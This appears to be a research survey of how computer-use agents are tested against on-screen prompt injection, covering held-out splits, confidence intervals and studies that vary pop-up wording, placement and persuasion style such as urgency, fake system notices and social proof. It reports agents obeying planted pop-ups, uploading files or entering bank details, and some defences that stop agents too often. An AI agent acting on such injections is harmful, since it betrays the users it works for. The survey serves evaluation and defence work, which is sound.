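# Held-out websites, layouts and attack styles in tests of computer-use agents against on-screen prompt injection

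## How a held-out test of injection resistance works

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking at screen positions and typing. In a typical setup, used by the benchmark *cua-speedrun* (2026), the agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels. It replies with an action, such as a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates or text to type. The environment carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent stops or reaches the task's limit. Some current agents, including the one in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), work from screenshots alone.

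A browser-use agent is similar to a computer-use agent, but it receives the page's elements as text, usually with a screenshot, and picks elements from a list. The two kinds of agent are therefore open to different attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a protocol for testing injection detectors on computer-use agents, places hostile text in three places: a visible banner on the screenshot, a node in the accessibility tree (the text description of the interface that screen readers use), and the output of a software tool. Only the banner can reach an agent that receives nothing but screenshots.

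An on-screen injection is text or an interface element that an attacker places on the agent's screen to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a hotel room, and an attacker might post a review on the hotel's page with an instruction to open a different web address. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), today's agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input without clearly separating them. In a screenshot, the booking form and the planted review are pixels in the same image, and nothing in the image marks either one as having authority.

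The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. Studies define that goal differently. One may count a single wrong click as a success, while another requires the agent to complete the whole hostile task. CAISI counted only completed tasks and found an average rate of 57% across five of them, which rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Rates from two studies are comparable only if the goals and the number of attempts match.

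Developers can lower the rate by training the agent itself to keep to the user's task when an injection is on screen. They can also leave the agent unchanged and train a detector, a separate model that inspects the page and flags injections. Results for one do not carry over to the other, because a detector only has to classify the page, while a trained agent has to disregard the injection and still finish the task. An injection that gets past a detector may also still fail, because the agent may ignore it.

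### Conditions to hold out

Training an agent on examples of attacks can teach it a general rule, roughly "act only on the user's instructions", or a narrow one, such as "ignore the yellow box at the top right of the shop page". Either rule brings the attack success rate on the training pages close to zero, so a tester can only tell them apart on pages where the narrow rule fails. A held-out test therefore uses a website, layout, position or attack style that the developers kept out of training.

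The website is the most obvious of these conditions. An agent that resists injections on a shopping site may rely on that site's vocabulary and page flow to do so. Visual layout can vary independently of the website, because one site can have desktop and mobile layouts or change its design, and two sites can share a template. The injection's position on the page can also vary. It may be in a pop-up over the content, in a comment far down the page or in an advertisement at the side. Attack style is the method of persuasion used in the injected text, such as a direct command, urgency, claimed authority or the appearance of an ordinary notice. Unlike the other three conditions, style is something the attacker can vary without limit and with almost no effort.

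Three other things often stay the same in training and test unintentionally. One is the attacker's goal. If every attack in the data tries to get a password typed into a form, an agent may learn to be careful only with passwords. Another is the task template, the fixed pattern from which the builders of a data set generate many similar user tasks. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector that reads records of agent behaviour, uses a split of 9,081 training, 1,733 validation and 1,722 test records in which no template occurs on both sides, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the task. The third is the model that wrote the attacks. Researchers commonly generate injections with a language model, and a model tends to reuse certain phrasings. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for text, the injections for medicine, law, finance and code differ in vocabulary, but GPT-4o-mini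 wrote all of them under one fixed prompt.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. It surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and found that only one of the eight meant to cover a whole domain, such as web browsing, held out tasks or had plans to. The paper also gives an example of what can happen without held-out tasks. An agent called STeP led the ranking on WebArena, a benchmark built on clones of six websites, with 35.8% of tasks solved, partly because its developers had written in fixed procedures for the tasks. One procedure reached a user's profile on the Reddit clone by adding a set ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. This example concerns ordinary task performance, but resistance to injection can rest on equally brittle shortcuts.

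A held-out attack style is new to the agent but was not chosen to defeat it, whereas an adaptive attack is revised in response to the defence under test. CAISI staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They used a random subset of user tasks in a simulated workplace, then tried the attacks on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. These agents used software tools rather than screens. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition that included computer-use agents, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every model at least once. A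 good score on a held-out style therefore shows that resistance extends beyond the training examples, but it does not establish the most that a determined attacker could achieve.

### Random splits, grouped splits and outside benchmarks

A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance. If a data set has 100 screenshots from each of ten sites and a fifth of them are drawn for the test, every site and every attack style will almost certainly appear in both sets. The test pages are new only in that the model has not processed those exact images.

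A grouped split puts every example of a given site, layout or style in either the training set or the test set. The idea is old and not specific to security. The user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives the example of medical data with several samples from each patient, where a flexible model may learn the features of particular patients and then fail on new ones. According to scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, the library's convenience function for dividing data cannot account for groups, so a researcher who uses it gets a random split. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares models that judge whether an answer is harmful, also grouped its data. Sixteen models had answered every question, and the paper kept all answers to the same question on one side of the split so that a judge could not succeed by remembering the question.

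The error can be large. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors for malicious text on 18 data sets with about 105,000 samples. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious sample above a random harmless one. When he split the samples randomly between training and testing, the AUC was 0.996. When he left one data set out of training at a time and tested on that one, it fell to 0.912, which means that wrong rankings rose from 4 in a thousand to 88. He attributes the drop to the detectors having partly learned to recognise the source. Six of the data sets were wholly malicious and five wholly harmless, so recognising the source was enough to classify their samples, and a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. But data sets that mixed the two classes also showed large gaps, up to 25 points of accuracy in one case. Fomin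 also points to an earlier detector whose developers had held out types of attack but trained and tested within the same data sets. Holding out one variable does not control for the others, so that detector could still have benefited from recognising the source.

An outside benchmark is a test set built by a different pipeline from the training data. This removes most accidental overlap, such as shared task templates or attacks written by the same model. Its weakness is that many factors change at once. If the attack success rate rises from 5% to 30% on an outside benchmark, the cause could be the sites, the attack styles, the attacker's goals or a looser definition of success. If the rate stays at 5%, the outside attacks may just be weak. Grouped splits and outside benchmarks measure different things, so a careful study has reason to use both.

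Graded tests of this kind are modelled on research into whether web agents can complete their tasks. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, trained on 1,009 of those tasks and set up three tests. The cross-task test is a random split, with 252 tasks on websites that also occur in training. The cross-website test has 177 tasks on websites absent from training but from familiar subject areas; *Synapse* (2023) counts ten such sites. The cross-domain test has 912 tasks from two subject areas withheld entirely from training, information and services. Their best agent, a browser-use agent that chose among page elements in text form, got 52.0% of steps right on the cross-task test, 38.9% on the cross-website test and 39.6% on the cross-domain test.

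The 13-point drop appears when the website is new, and a new subject area does not increase it. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from the variety of page designs and interaction logic. *AdaptAgent* (2024) later found that some tasks in the cross-task test were highly similar to training tasks, which may have inflated the 52.0%. New websites also vary in how much they resemble the training sites. *Go-Browse* (2025) sorted another benchmark's sites into those that resembled its training sites and those that did not, and a rival agent overtook its own on the unfamiliar ones. *WebLINX* (2024), a benchmark of web navigation through dialogue, has four separate out-of-domain tests as well as an in-domain one.

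An agent that gets lost on an unfamiliar site loses points in Mind2Web, but in an injection test the same confusion can make it look resistant, because an agent that cannot find the right button cannot carry out the attacker's goal either. A low attack success rate on new sites therefore means little without knowing how the untrained agent performs on the same pages.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer has ten websites and six attack styles, which make 60 combinations. She holds out two sites and one style, so training covers the 40 combinations of the other eight sites and five styles. The two new sites with the five familiar styles give 10 combinations that test new sites alone. The eight familiar sites with the new style give 8 that test the new style alone. The remaining 2 pair a new site with the new style.

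Before training, attacks succeed 80% of the time in every cell. After training the rate is 4% on fresh pages from the 40 seen cells, 6% on the new sites and 35% with the new style. For each group, the reduction is

R = 1 − (trained rate / untrained rate),

so that R = 1 means the attacks never work any more and R = 0 means that training achieved nothing. Dividing a group's R by the R of the seen cells gives the portion of the gain that survives the change.

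| Cells | Number | Untrained | Trained | R | Ratio to seen cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen sites, seen styles | 40 | 80% | 4% | 0.95 | 1 |
| New sites, seen styles | 10 | 80% | 6% | 0.925 | 0.97 |
| Seen sites, new style | 8 | 80% | 35% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| New sites, new style | 2 | 80% | left open | | |

Nearly all of the gain carries over to new sites, and about three fifths of it to the new style. With a random split, the developer would have seen only a figure near 4%. Averaging the 18 cells with one novelty would have given 19%, which is not the rate for either group. If the two losses simply multiply, about 0.58 of the gain (0.97 × 0.59) should survive in the two cells where both the site and the style are new, and the trained agent's rate there should be about 36%. A rate of 60% would mean that the agent resists a new style only where the surroundings are familiar.

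R divides by the untrained rate because that rate can vary. Suppose the new style had succeeded only 40% of the time before training. The same 35% afterwards would give R = 0.125, and the developer would conclude that training had barely reduced this style's success rate. The ratio is also unreliable when the untrained rate is low. A fall from 5% to 4% gives R = 0.2, but a handful of runs could produce or erase that difference.

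Some published work reports results for all four kinds of cell. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a paper on a detector for attempts to extract a model's confidential text, reports separate results for familiar material, new content, new attack templates, and new content combined with new templates. Tests of agents cover the full grid less often, because each additional held-out combination may require retraining the agent.

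### What a few sites can show

Suppose the developer runs 50 attacks on new sites and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p) to the power 50. For p = 6%, that is about 4.5%, so a true rate just under 6% is still compatible with the result at the customary 95% level. Medical researchers have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval as about 3/n when there are no events in n trials. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 runs with no successful attacks.

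In the worked example, 50 runs were too few to distinguish the 4% rate on seen cells from the 6% rate on new sites. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,900 independent runs in each group, while a few dozen would be enough to detect the gap between 4% and 35%. Small tests can therefore expose a large failure of transfer but are poor at confirming that transfer is complete.

Runs on the same website are not independent, although everything above assumed they were. They share page structure, menus and visual design, so an agent that overlooks an injection once will tend to overlook it again. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary benchmark tasks within one application, and finds that confidence intervals that ignore the correlation are far too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that if the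 scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation. For one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, he found that accounting for clustering made the standard error about three times as large.

A standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of AI systems, divides the number of runs by the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. If a test has 25 runs on each of two held-out sites and ρ is a modest 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 50 runs are then equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the upper limit after no successful injections rises from 6% to roughly 18%. The correlation may well be higher. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, measured 0.48 between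 repeated trials of the same task. Trials of one task are a tighter grouping than runs on one website, but if the figure held for 50 runs on a single site, they would be equivalent to about two independent runs.

Even that is optimistic when the test has only one site, because estimating ρ requires comparing sites. Fifty runs on one site give a fair estimate of the rate on that site, but finding out how much the rate differs elsewhere requires more sites, and even 5,000 runs on the same one would not help. The same is true of styles, so the developer in the example, who held out one style, has in effect a sample of one. She could hold out each of the six styles in turn, but that would mean six full training runs of the agent. Fomin was able to do this with his data sets because his detectors were small classifiers that take little compute to fit.

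### Why harmless pages belong in the test

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, and so does one whose detector stops it on every page. The attack success rate alone cannot distinguish these useless agents from well-defended ones. A test therefore also needs harmless pages from the held-out sites and layouts, because a defence can be too cautious on unfamiliar pages even if it is not on familiar ones.

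The relevant measure for a detector is its false alarm rate, the share of harmless pages that it flags. Even a low rate adds up over a task. If a detector flags 2% of harmless pages, a task takes the agent through 30 of them, and the alarms are independent, about 45% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. Unfamiliar formatting also raises this rate. When *PIDS-Bench* changed the form of the input, for example by wrapping it in the format of a tool's output, the main failure was more false alarms on harmless text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors under changed attacks, uses a related test set called NotInject, which consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. A detector that has learned these words rather than the intent behind them will flag the prompts.

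The threshold at which the detector raises an alarm needs testing as much as the detector itself, because a threshold set to give 1% false alarms on the training sites may give a different rate elsewhere. In a fair test, the developer fixes the threshold beforehand and reports the rates of false alarms and missed attacks on the held-out sites.

A trained agent doesn't raise false alarms that can be counted, so the tester measures how often it completes the user's task on harmless pages, before and after training. The hard cases are pages that contain legitimate instructions. A checkout page may tell the visitor to tick a box before paying, and a form may require a date in a certain format. An agent that has learned to ignore all on-screen instructions will resist every injection but fail these tasks.

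## Pop-up experiments that vary wording, appearance and placement

A tester who cannot hold out every condition needs to know which features of the screen affect agents. If agents treat red and black text alike, the tester will probably learn little by keeping red text out of training. A feature that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 10% belongs in the test. Several experiments have changed one feature of an injection at a time and counted how often agents acted on the injection. Nearly all of them used existing agents without further training, and none trained a detector.

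### The parts of a pop-up

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, built pop-ups from four parts. The attention hook is a few words meant to catch the agent's attention, by default a summary of the user's task. The instruction tells the agent where to click. The banner is a label, by default "OK", that makes the pop-up look like a button. The alternative text describes the image in the page's code and reaches only agents that read the accessibility tree. The default design requires the attacker to know the user's task, which a real attacker seldom would.

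Zhang and colleagues placed the pop-ups in two existing test environments. They took 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, which has tasks in desktop applications, and set a limit of 15 steps. They took 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, which has web tasks that involve images, and set a limit of 30 steps. On OSWorld they tested computer-use agents and tagged agents, which receive a screenshot with a number on every clickable element, plus the accessibility tree as text. On VisualWebArena they tested only tagged agents, which are similar to browser-use agents.

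The attack success rate is measured per step rather than per run, as the share of steps with a pop-up on the screen in which the agent clicked it. With five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use agents clicked a pop-up in 80% to 100% of these steps. Tagged agents did so in 89% to 95% of steps on OSWorld and 62% to 78% on VisualWebArena. Averaged over the three set-ups, task completion fell from about 35% to 18%. Most of the loss was on OSWorld, where no agent under attack completed more than 10% of its tasks. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks take five steps or fewer, so an agent could click several pop-ups and still finish. The experiment discarded each click on a pop-up, whereas clicking a real pop-up might have opened a hostile site or started a download.

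Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the pop-up, usually changing one part at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. These models are long out of date, so the comparisons are of more lasting use than the attack success rates.

| Pop-up | Computer-use agent, OSWorld | Tagged agent, OSWorld | Tagged agent, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
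| Hook is a fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Hook is a guess at the user's task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Instruction gives no exact target | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Banner reads "advertisement" | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| No alternative text | not applicable | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The agents almost never clicked a box without text, and halving the size of a box with text lowered attack success by at most 6 points, so they were evidently responding to the words. The blank boxes still reduced the tagged agent's task completion on OSWorld from 52% to 38%, although it hardly ever clicked them.

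Pop-ups worked much better on every agent when their wording was relevant to the user's task. When the attacker had to guess the task from what was on the screen, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 54% for the computer-use agent and from 62% to 8% on VisualWebArena. An attack style that often works on one kind of agent may also rarely work on another. The virus alert worked almost as well as the default on the computer-use agent but hardly ever on the tagged agent on VisualWebArena. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tagged agents recognised the alert because they also received it as text, the form used in most safety training.

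The drop to 11% occurred because the computer-use agent had trouble locating the pop-up on the screen without coordinates in the message. The agent was not resisting the attack, and one that locates buttons more accurately would lose this protection.

These pop-ups later served as an outside benchmark for a detector called WARD. Newer tests generate relevant pop-ups automatically. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, a language model writes each pop-up to fit the three preceding screenshots, and the agent can dismiss it with a click.

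### Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple defence, adding a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task) that told the agent to ignore pop-ups. The computer-use agent's attack success rate rose from 93.3% to 95.9%. A second sentence, about ignoring instructions to click, lowered it to 52.0%, but the rate for the tagged agent on VisualWebArena stayed at 60%.

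Repeating the warning at every step worked much better. The computer-use agent clicked the pop-up on 5.9% of steps, but at least once in 32% of tasks. These figures are consistent, because a 5.9% chance of clicking at each step, if independent, gives a 32% chance of at least one click after about six steps. A per-step rate can therefore make a defence look several times stronger than a per-task rate does. The agent completed 8% of tasks, compared with 2% without the warning and 18% without any attack.

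They then reworded the pop-up's instruction slightly, without searching for a stronger attack. The rate rose to 10.4% of steps and 44% of tasks (22 of 50, up from 16). This was in effect a small held-out test of wording, though the defence being tested was a prompt rather than a trained agent. The result suggests that the defence depended on the pop-up's wording, but 50 tasks are too few to establish by how much.

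### EVA's comparison of message and appearance

Zhang and colleagues varied the size of their pop-ups but did not systematically test colour or position. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three in a pilot study. EVA is an automated method for rewriting pop-up messages, and the pilot was meant to decide whether it should also change the pop-up's appearance. The pilot used 100 tasks on static copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube. The researchers kept the message the same and made 18 versions of the pop-up by combining three sizes, three positions (left, middle or right of the screen) and two text colours (black or red).

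The agents were GPT-4V and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Across the versions, the attack's success rate stayed between 13.3% and 19.4% against Qwen2.5-VL and between 28.3% and 40.0% against GPT-4V. Red text did not consistently help the attack; in one position it lowered the rate against Qwen2.5-VL from 19.4% to 14.4%. Rewriting the message while keeping the appearance fixed had a far larger effect. In the main experiment, on 252 tasks, it raised the rate from 16.2% to 68.4% against Qwen2.5-VL and from 23.6% to 61.4% against GPT-4V. Lu and colleagues conclude that once a pop-up is visible, its message, not its appearance, determines whether the attack succeeds.

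The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers searched for effective messages but only sampled 18 appearances, all opaque white boxes in plain view. A search for effective appearances might have found larger gains. Every appearance was also tested with the same weak message, so the pilot doesn't show whether appearance matters more when a message is nearly convincing. The pilot was also too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. With 100 tasks per version, a rate near one third has a standard error of almost 5 points, so GPT-4V's range of 11.7 points could be mostly chance or could include a real effect of several points.

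Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a more balanced comparison in *LaSM*, but used a different measure. They counted how often an agent closed the pop-up and treated every other action as a failure, including a harmless click elsewhere. Their 12 styles combined three sizes, highlighted or plain text, and messages that were either relevant or irrelevant to the user's task. With no defence, Qwen2-VL-7B closed about 22% of small pop-ups and 12% of large ones. Relevance mattered less, as the model closed 18.9% of pop-ups with irrelevant messages and 14.8% of those with relevant ones. For a second model, LLaVA-v1.6, relevance lowered the rate from 68.6% to 60.8%, but the model closed large pop-ups at least as often as small ones. The importance of appearance relative to relevance can therefore differ between models, even when every attack is a pop-up.

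### Which messages worked on which agents

EVA's rewriting used two strategies. The trust strategy makes the pop-up resemble an official system notice, and the urgency strategy adds pressure or a claim that the user's task cannot continue until the agent responds. Trust accounted for 74% of the successful rewrites against GPT-4V, 86% against Qwen3-VL-8B, 91% against Qwen2.5-VL and 98% against UI-TARS-1.5, a model built for computer use. Urgency accounted for 76% of the successful rewrites against GUI-Owl and 80% against the older Qwen2-VL.

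EVA chose each strategy according to how the previous attempt had failed. It used trust if the agent had closed the pop-up and urgency if the agent had ignored it. An agent that habitually closes pop-ups would therefore receive mostly trust messages and succumb mostly to those, so these shares don't show which strategy works best on each agent. In an earlier exploration by the same researchers, with a wider choice of styles, the split for Qwen2.5-VL was much more even, at 51% trust and 44% urgency. The effective messages all made the pop-up seem relevant by presenting it as something the agent had to deal with before it could finish the user's task. This fits the large effect of the task summary in the earlier pop-up study.

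Success rates also varied by website. EVA's messages succeeded against GPT-4V on 94.7% of Amazon tasks but only 18.5% of Gmail tasks, where the messages it started from had succeeded on 26.4%. EVA wrote different messages for each site, so the gap cannot be attributed to the page alone. An average across sites can hide a low success rate on one of them.

Newer agents were not reliably safer. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average attack success rate of 84.7%, against 68.4% for its predecessor. When Lu and colleagues ran the version of the older pop-up attack that guesses the user's task, it succeeded 58.9% of the time on Qwen3-VL and 26.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that safety training may, paradoxically, teach models to defer to anything that looks like a system notice. But their models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

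### Commands in the fine print

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested commands buried in text that people tend to skip, unlike pop-ups, which are designed to be noticed. They took 39 tasks on 19 real websites from Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues' data set of web tasks, and modified each page in six ways, producing 234 pages. In the fine-print version, a privacy policy appeared before the agent could finish, and its text included a command and a plausible reason for collecting sensitive data. In another, the form had an extra field for irrelevant information, such as a credit score in a flight search.

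The study tested OpenAI's Operator, a computer-use agent, and five language models in a common browser framework. The paper describes all six as working from screenshots, but Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 accept only text, so they must have read the page as text. Thirty-nine people did the same tasks with invented personal details.

| | Command in the privacy policy | Unexplained extra field |
|---|---|---|
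| Operator | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 26% |
| People | 90% | 74% |

Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 went on to enter sensitive data. Chen and colleagues argue that people fail because they do not read the policy, while agents fail because they read all of it and give the small print the same weight as everything else. The figures for people and agents are not strictly comparable, because an agent had to carry out the hidden command, whereas a person only had to agree and then fill in what the page requested. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on users to catch what an agent misses. Operator had low rates, but it stopped or asked for confirmation so often that it completed only 49% of the tasks with the fine-print policy, compared with 97% for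 GPT-4o.

The experiment does not show whether inconspicuous text is more dangerous than conspicuous text, because the privacy policy differed from the extra field both in its placement and in giving a reason for the request. A version with the same words in large type at the top of the page would have separated the effect of placement from that of the stated reason. The policy was also a pop-up, so the study extends the evidence to a different kind of text more than to a different place on the page.

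Another of the six modifications, which needed no persuasion, switched on a paid subscription in advance, and agents left it on in 74% to 100% of tasks. An agent can thus serve an attacker's purpose by doing nothing, and how it responds to messages has little bearing on this.

### Beyond pop-ups

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest check on EVA's conclusion. It tested injections placed in ordinary page content, such as posts, profiles and calendar entries, on copies of six popular sites. The browser-use agents read the accessibility tree, though the paper reports that screenshots made very little difference to the rates. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link once. Across 630 combinations of task and injection, attacks succeeded 13% of the time against GPT-5, 20% against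 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% against DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5's rate is far below those in the 2024 pop-up study, but the attacks and the measure were different, so the newer model cannot be credited with the whole gap.

Wording also mattered here. When Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text so that it referred to the user's task, the average rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food-delivery site. The samples were small, at 35 injections per model, and the increase was uneven. GPT-5 went only from one success to two on the calendar site and stayed at none on the food-delivery site.

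The type of element and its placement affected success at least as much as wording did. On one email task, the same 35 injections succeeded 46% of the time with a button and 6% with a link against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 66% and 9%. EVA's pilot did not vary the type of element, which is separate from both message and visual style. Placement mattered just as much. On the copy of LinkedIn, the user wanted to know where a candidate was allowed to work. An injection in a random post succeeded 4% of the time, and one in the candidate's "About" section succeeded 52% of the time. The agent was looking for the answer in the profile, so an instruction there was more likely to be read and to seem relevant.

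The ranking of persuasive styles changed too. In EVA's exploration, social proof (the suggestion that others have already complied) and threats together made up 3.4% of successes. Korgul and colleagues used every style equally often and found social proof the most effective, succeeding in about 32% of runs, compared with 24% for authority. DeepSeek-R1 was among the models most often misled by authority, while GPT-5 was more susceptible to social proof. If a test holds out a single style, the choice of style could therefore make one agent look robust and another fragile. Testing with attacks collected on a weak agent carries a similar risk. On average, 82.5% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

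The clearest effect of appearance was found in a study without attacks. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents harmless pages from five shopping, travel and news sites and changed the look of one item but not its text. A coloured background raised the share of clicks on the item by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Moving the item from the top of the list to the sidebar cut its share from 25.6% to 6.0% for UI-TARS and from 36.4% to 5.5% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. Fonts and text colour had little consistent effect, although text colour is one of the three features that EVA's pilot varied. The agents were choosing among similar offers rather than deciding whether to obey an instruction, so the figures do not transfer directly to injections. They do show that position and background affect what an agent attends to, and an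 agent must notice an injection before it can follow it.

EVA's conclusion thus holds for the conspicuous pop-ups with different messages that it tested, although message and setting interact even there. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses pop-ups that hide their purpose, attacks with the same goal succeeded against a computer-use agent 55.7% or 90.0% of the time, depending on the pop-up. For a held-out test, relevance to the task, type of element and position on the page are therefore priorities alongside attack style, ahead of text colour or modest changes in size.

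That order applies to agents before training. If an agent has learned a narrow rule, such as distrusting white boxes, a colour that made no difference before may determine whether it falls for a pop-up. Training can also make agents worse at handling pop-ups. Yan and colleagues tested their two agents after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The training was meant to steer the agents away from pop-ups, but Qwen2-VL-7B then closed 10.5% of the relevant ones, down from 14.8%, and LLaVA closed 44.9%, down from 60.8%. Yan and colleagues explain this by saying that the training made the agents keener to complete the user's task, and so more inclined to click on anything that appeared to be part of it.

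## VPI-Bench, RedTeamCUA and other benchmarks without a training set

The pop-up experiments mostly changed one feature of an injection at a time. Benchmarks change the whole setting by placing injections on several platforms, and they report a rate for each. The four benchmark papers below tested existing agents and trained neither an agent nor a detector, so they held nothing out. Their rates can show whether resistance carries over to a new website only if the agent was not trained on that website, and only the agent's developer knows what was in its training data.

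### How VPI-Bench is built

*VPI-Bench* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) contains 306 test cases on five platforms. Cao, Lim and colleagues rebuilt the core functions of each platform and planted a visible injection in every case. They wrote the hostile task openly in each injection, whereas some later tests use pop-ups disguised as ordinary notices. The task may be to upload a file from the user's computer, copy bank details from a file into a form, or run commands. The attacker knows neither the user's task nor how the agent works.

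| Platform | User's task | Form of the injection | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Buy the cheapest glasses | Pop-up | 79 |
| Booking.com | Book the cheapest hotel in New York | Pop-up | 79 |
| BBC News | Summarise today's news | Pop-up | 79 |
| Messenger | Reply to messages | Chat message | 23 |
| Email | Reply to emails, or summarise them | Email | 46 |

VPI-Bench counts attempts and successes separately. An attempt is any action towards the hostile task, and a success requires the agent to finish it. Three language models judge each run from its record by majority vote. On 100 records that the researchers had labelled by hand, the majority vote matched their labels for 98% of attempts and 95% of successes.

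The distinction between attempting and completing the hostile task matters most for weak agents. The 7B version of UI-TARS attempted the task in 79% of the Amazon cases it was given and 70% of the Messenger ones, but never completed it. Counting only completed attacks would therefore make it the safest agent in the study.

### Rates by platform and agent

Cao and colleagues ran two Claude models as computer-use agents and six models as browser-use agents. The table gives attempts first and successes second, averaged over three runs.

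| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser-use | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
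| GPT-5, browser-use | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser-use | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 94.7% / 84.2% | 86.7% / 73.3% | 56.7% / 46.7% |

The other three browser-use agents followed the same pattern as GPT-5 and Gemini. They attempted the injected task in at least 94% of cases on the three pop-up platforms and in fewer cases on Messenger and Email.

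The platforms have no fixed order of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safest on BBC News and among the most exposed on Messenger when run as a computer-use agent, but as a browser-use agent it attempted every hostile task on BBC News and fewer than a quarter on Messenger. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' lower rates on pop-up attacks to Anthropic's defences, which their conference slides describe as fine-tuning against injections plus a proprietary classifier. However, the tasks also differ. The 219 computer-use cases mostly target files and commands on the user's machine, while the 87 browser-use cases mostly target files in a Google Drive account.

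The fairest comparison between platforms is among Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, because they share the same form of injection and the same list of hostile tasks. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a computer-use agent, attempted three times as many of these tasks on Booking.com as on BBC News. Cao and colleagues offer two reasons. Summarising the news requires no personal data or access to the local machine, so a request for either is out of place. Pop-ups are also uncommon on the BBC's site and may seem less credible there. The results cannot separate the effect of the user's task from that of the website, because every BBC case has the same user task.

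### Replying to emails and summarising them

Email is the only platform in VPI-Bench with two user tasks. Cao and colleagues compared them using Gemini 2.5 Pro as a browser-use agent and the same list of hostile tasks. The agent attempted the hostile task in 16.67% of runs when the user wanted the emails summarised and in 96.67% when the user wanted replies. They attribute the difference to the fact that replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more looks like part of the user's task.

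Each of these percentages comes from ten cases run three times, so the comparison is between 5 attempts in 30 runs and 29 in 30. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points.

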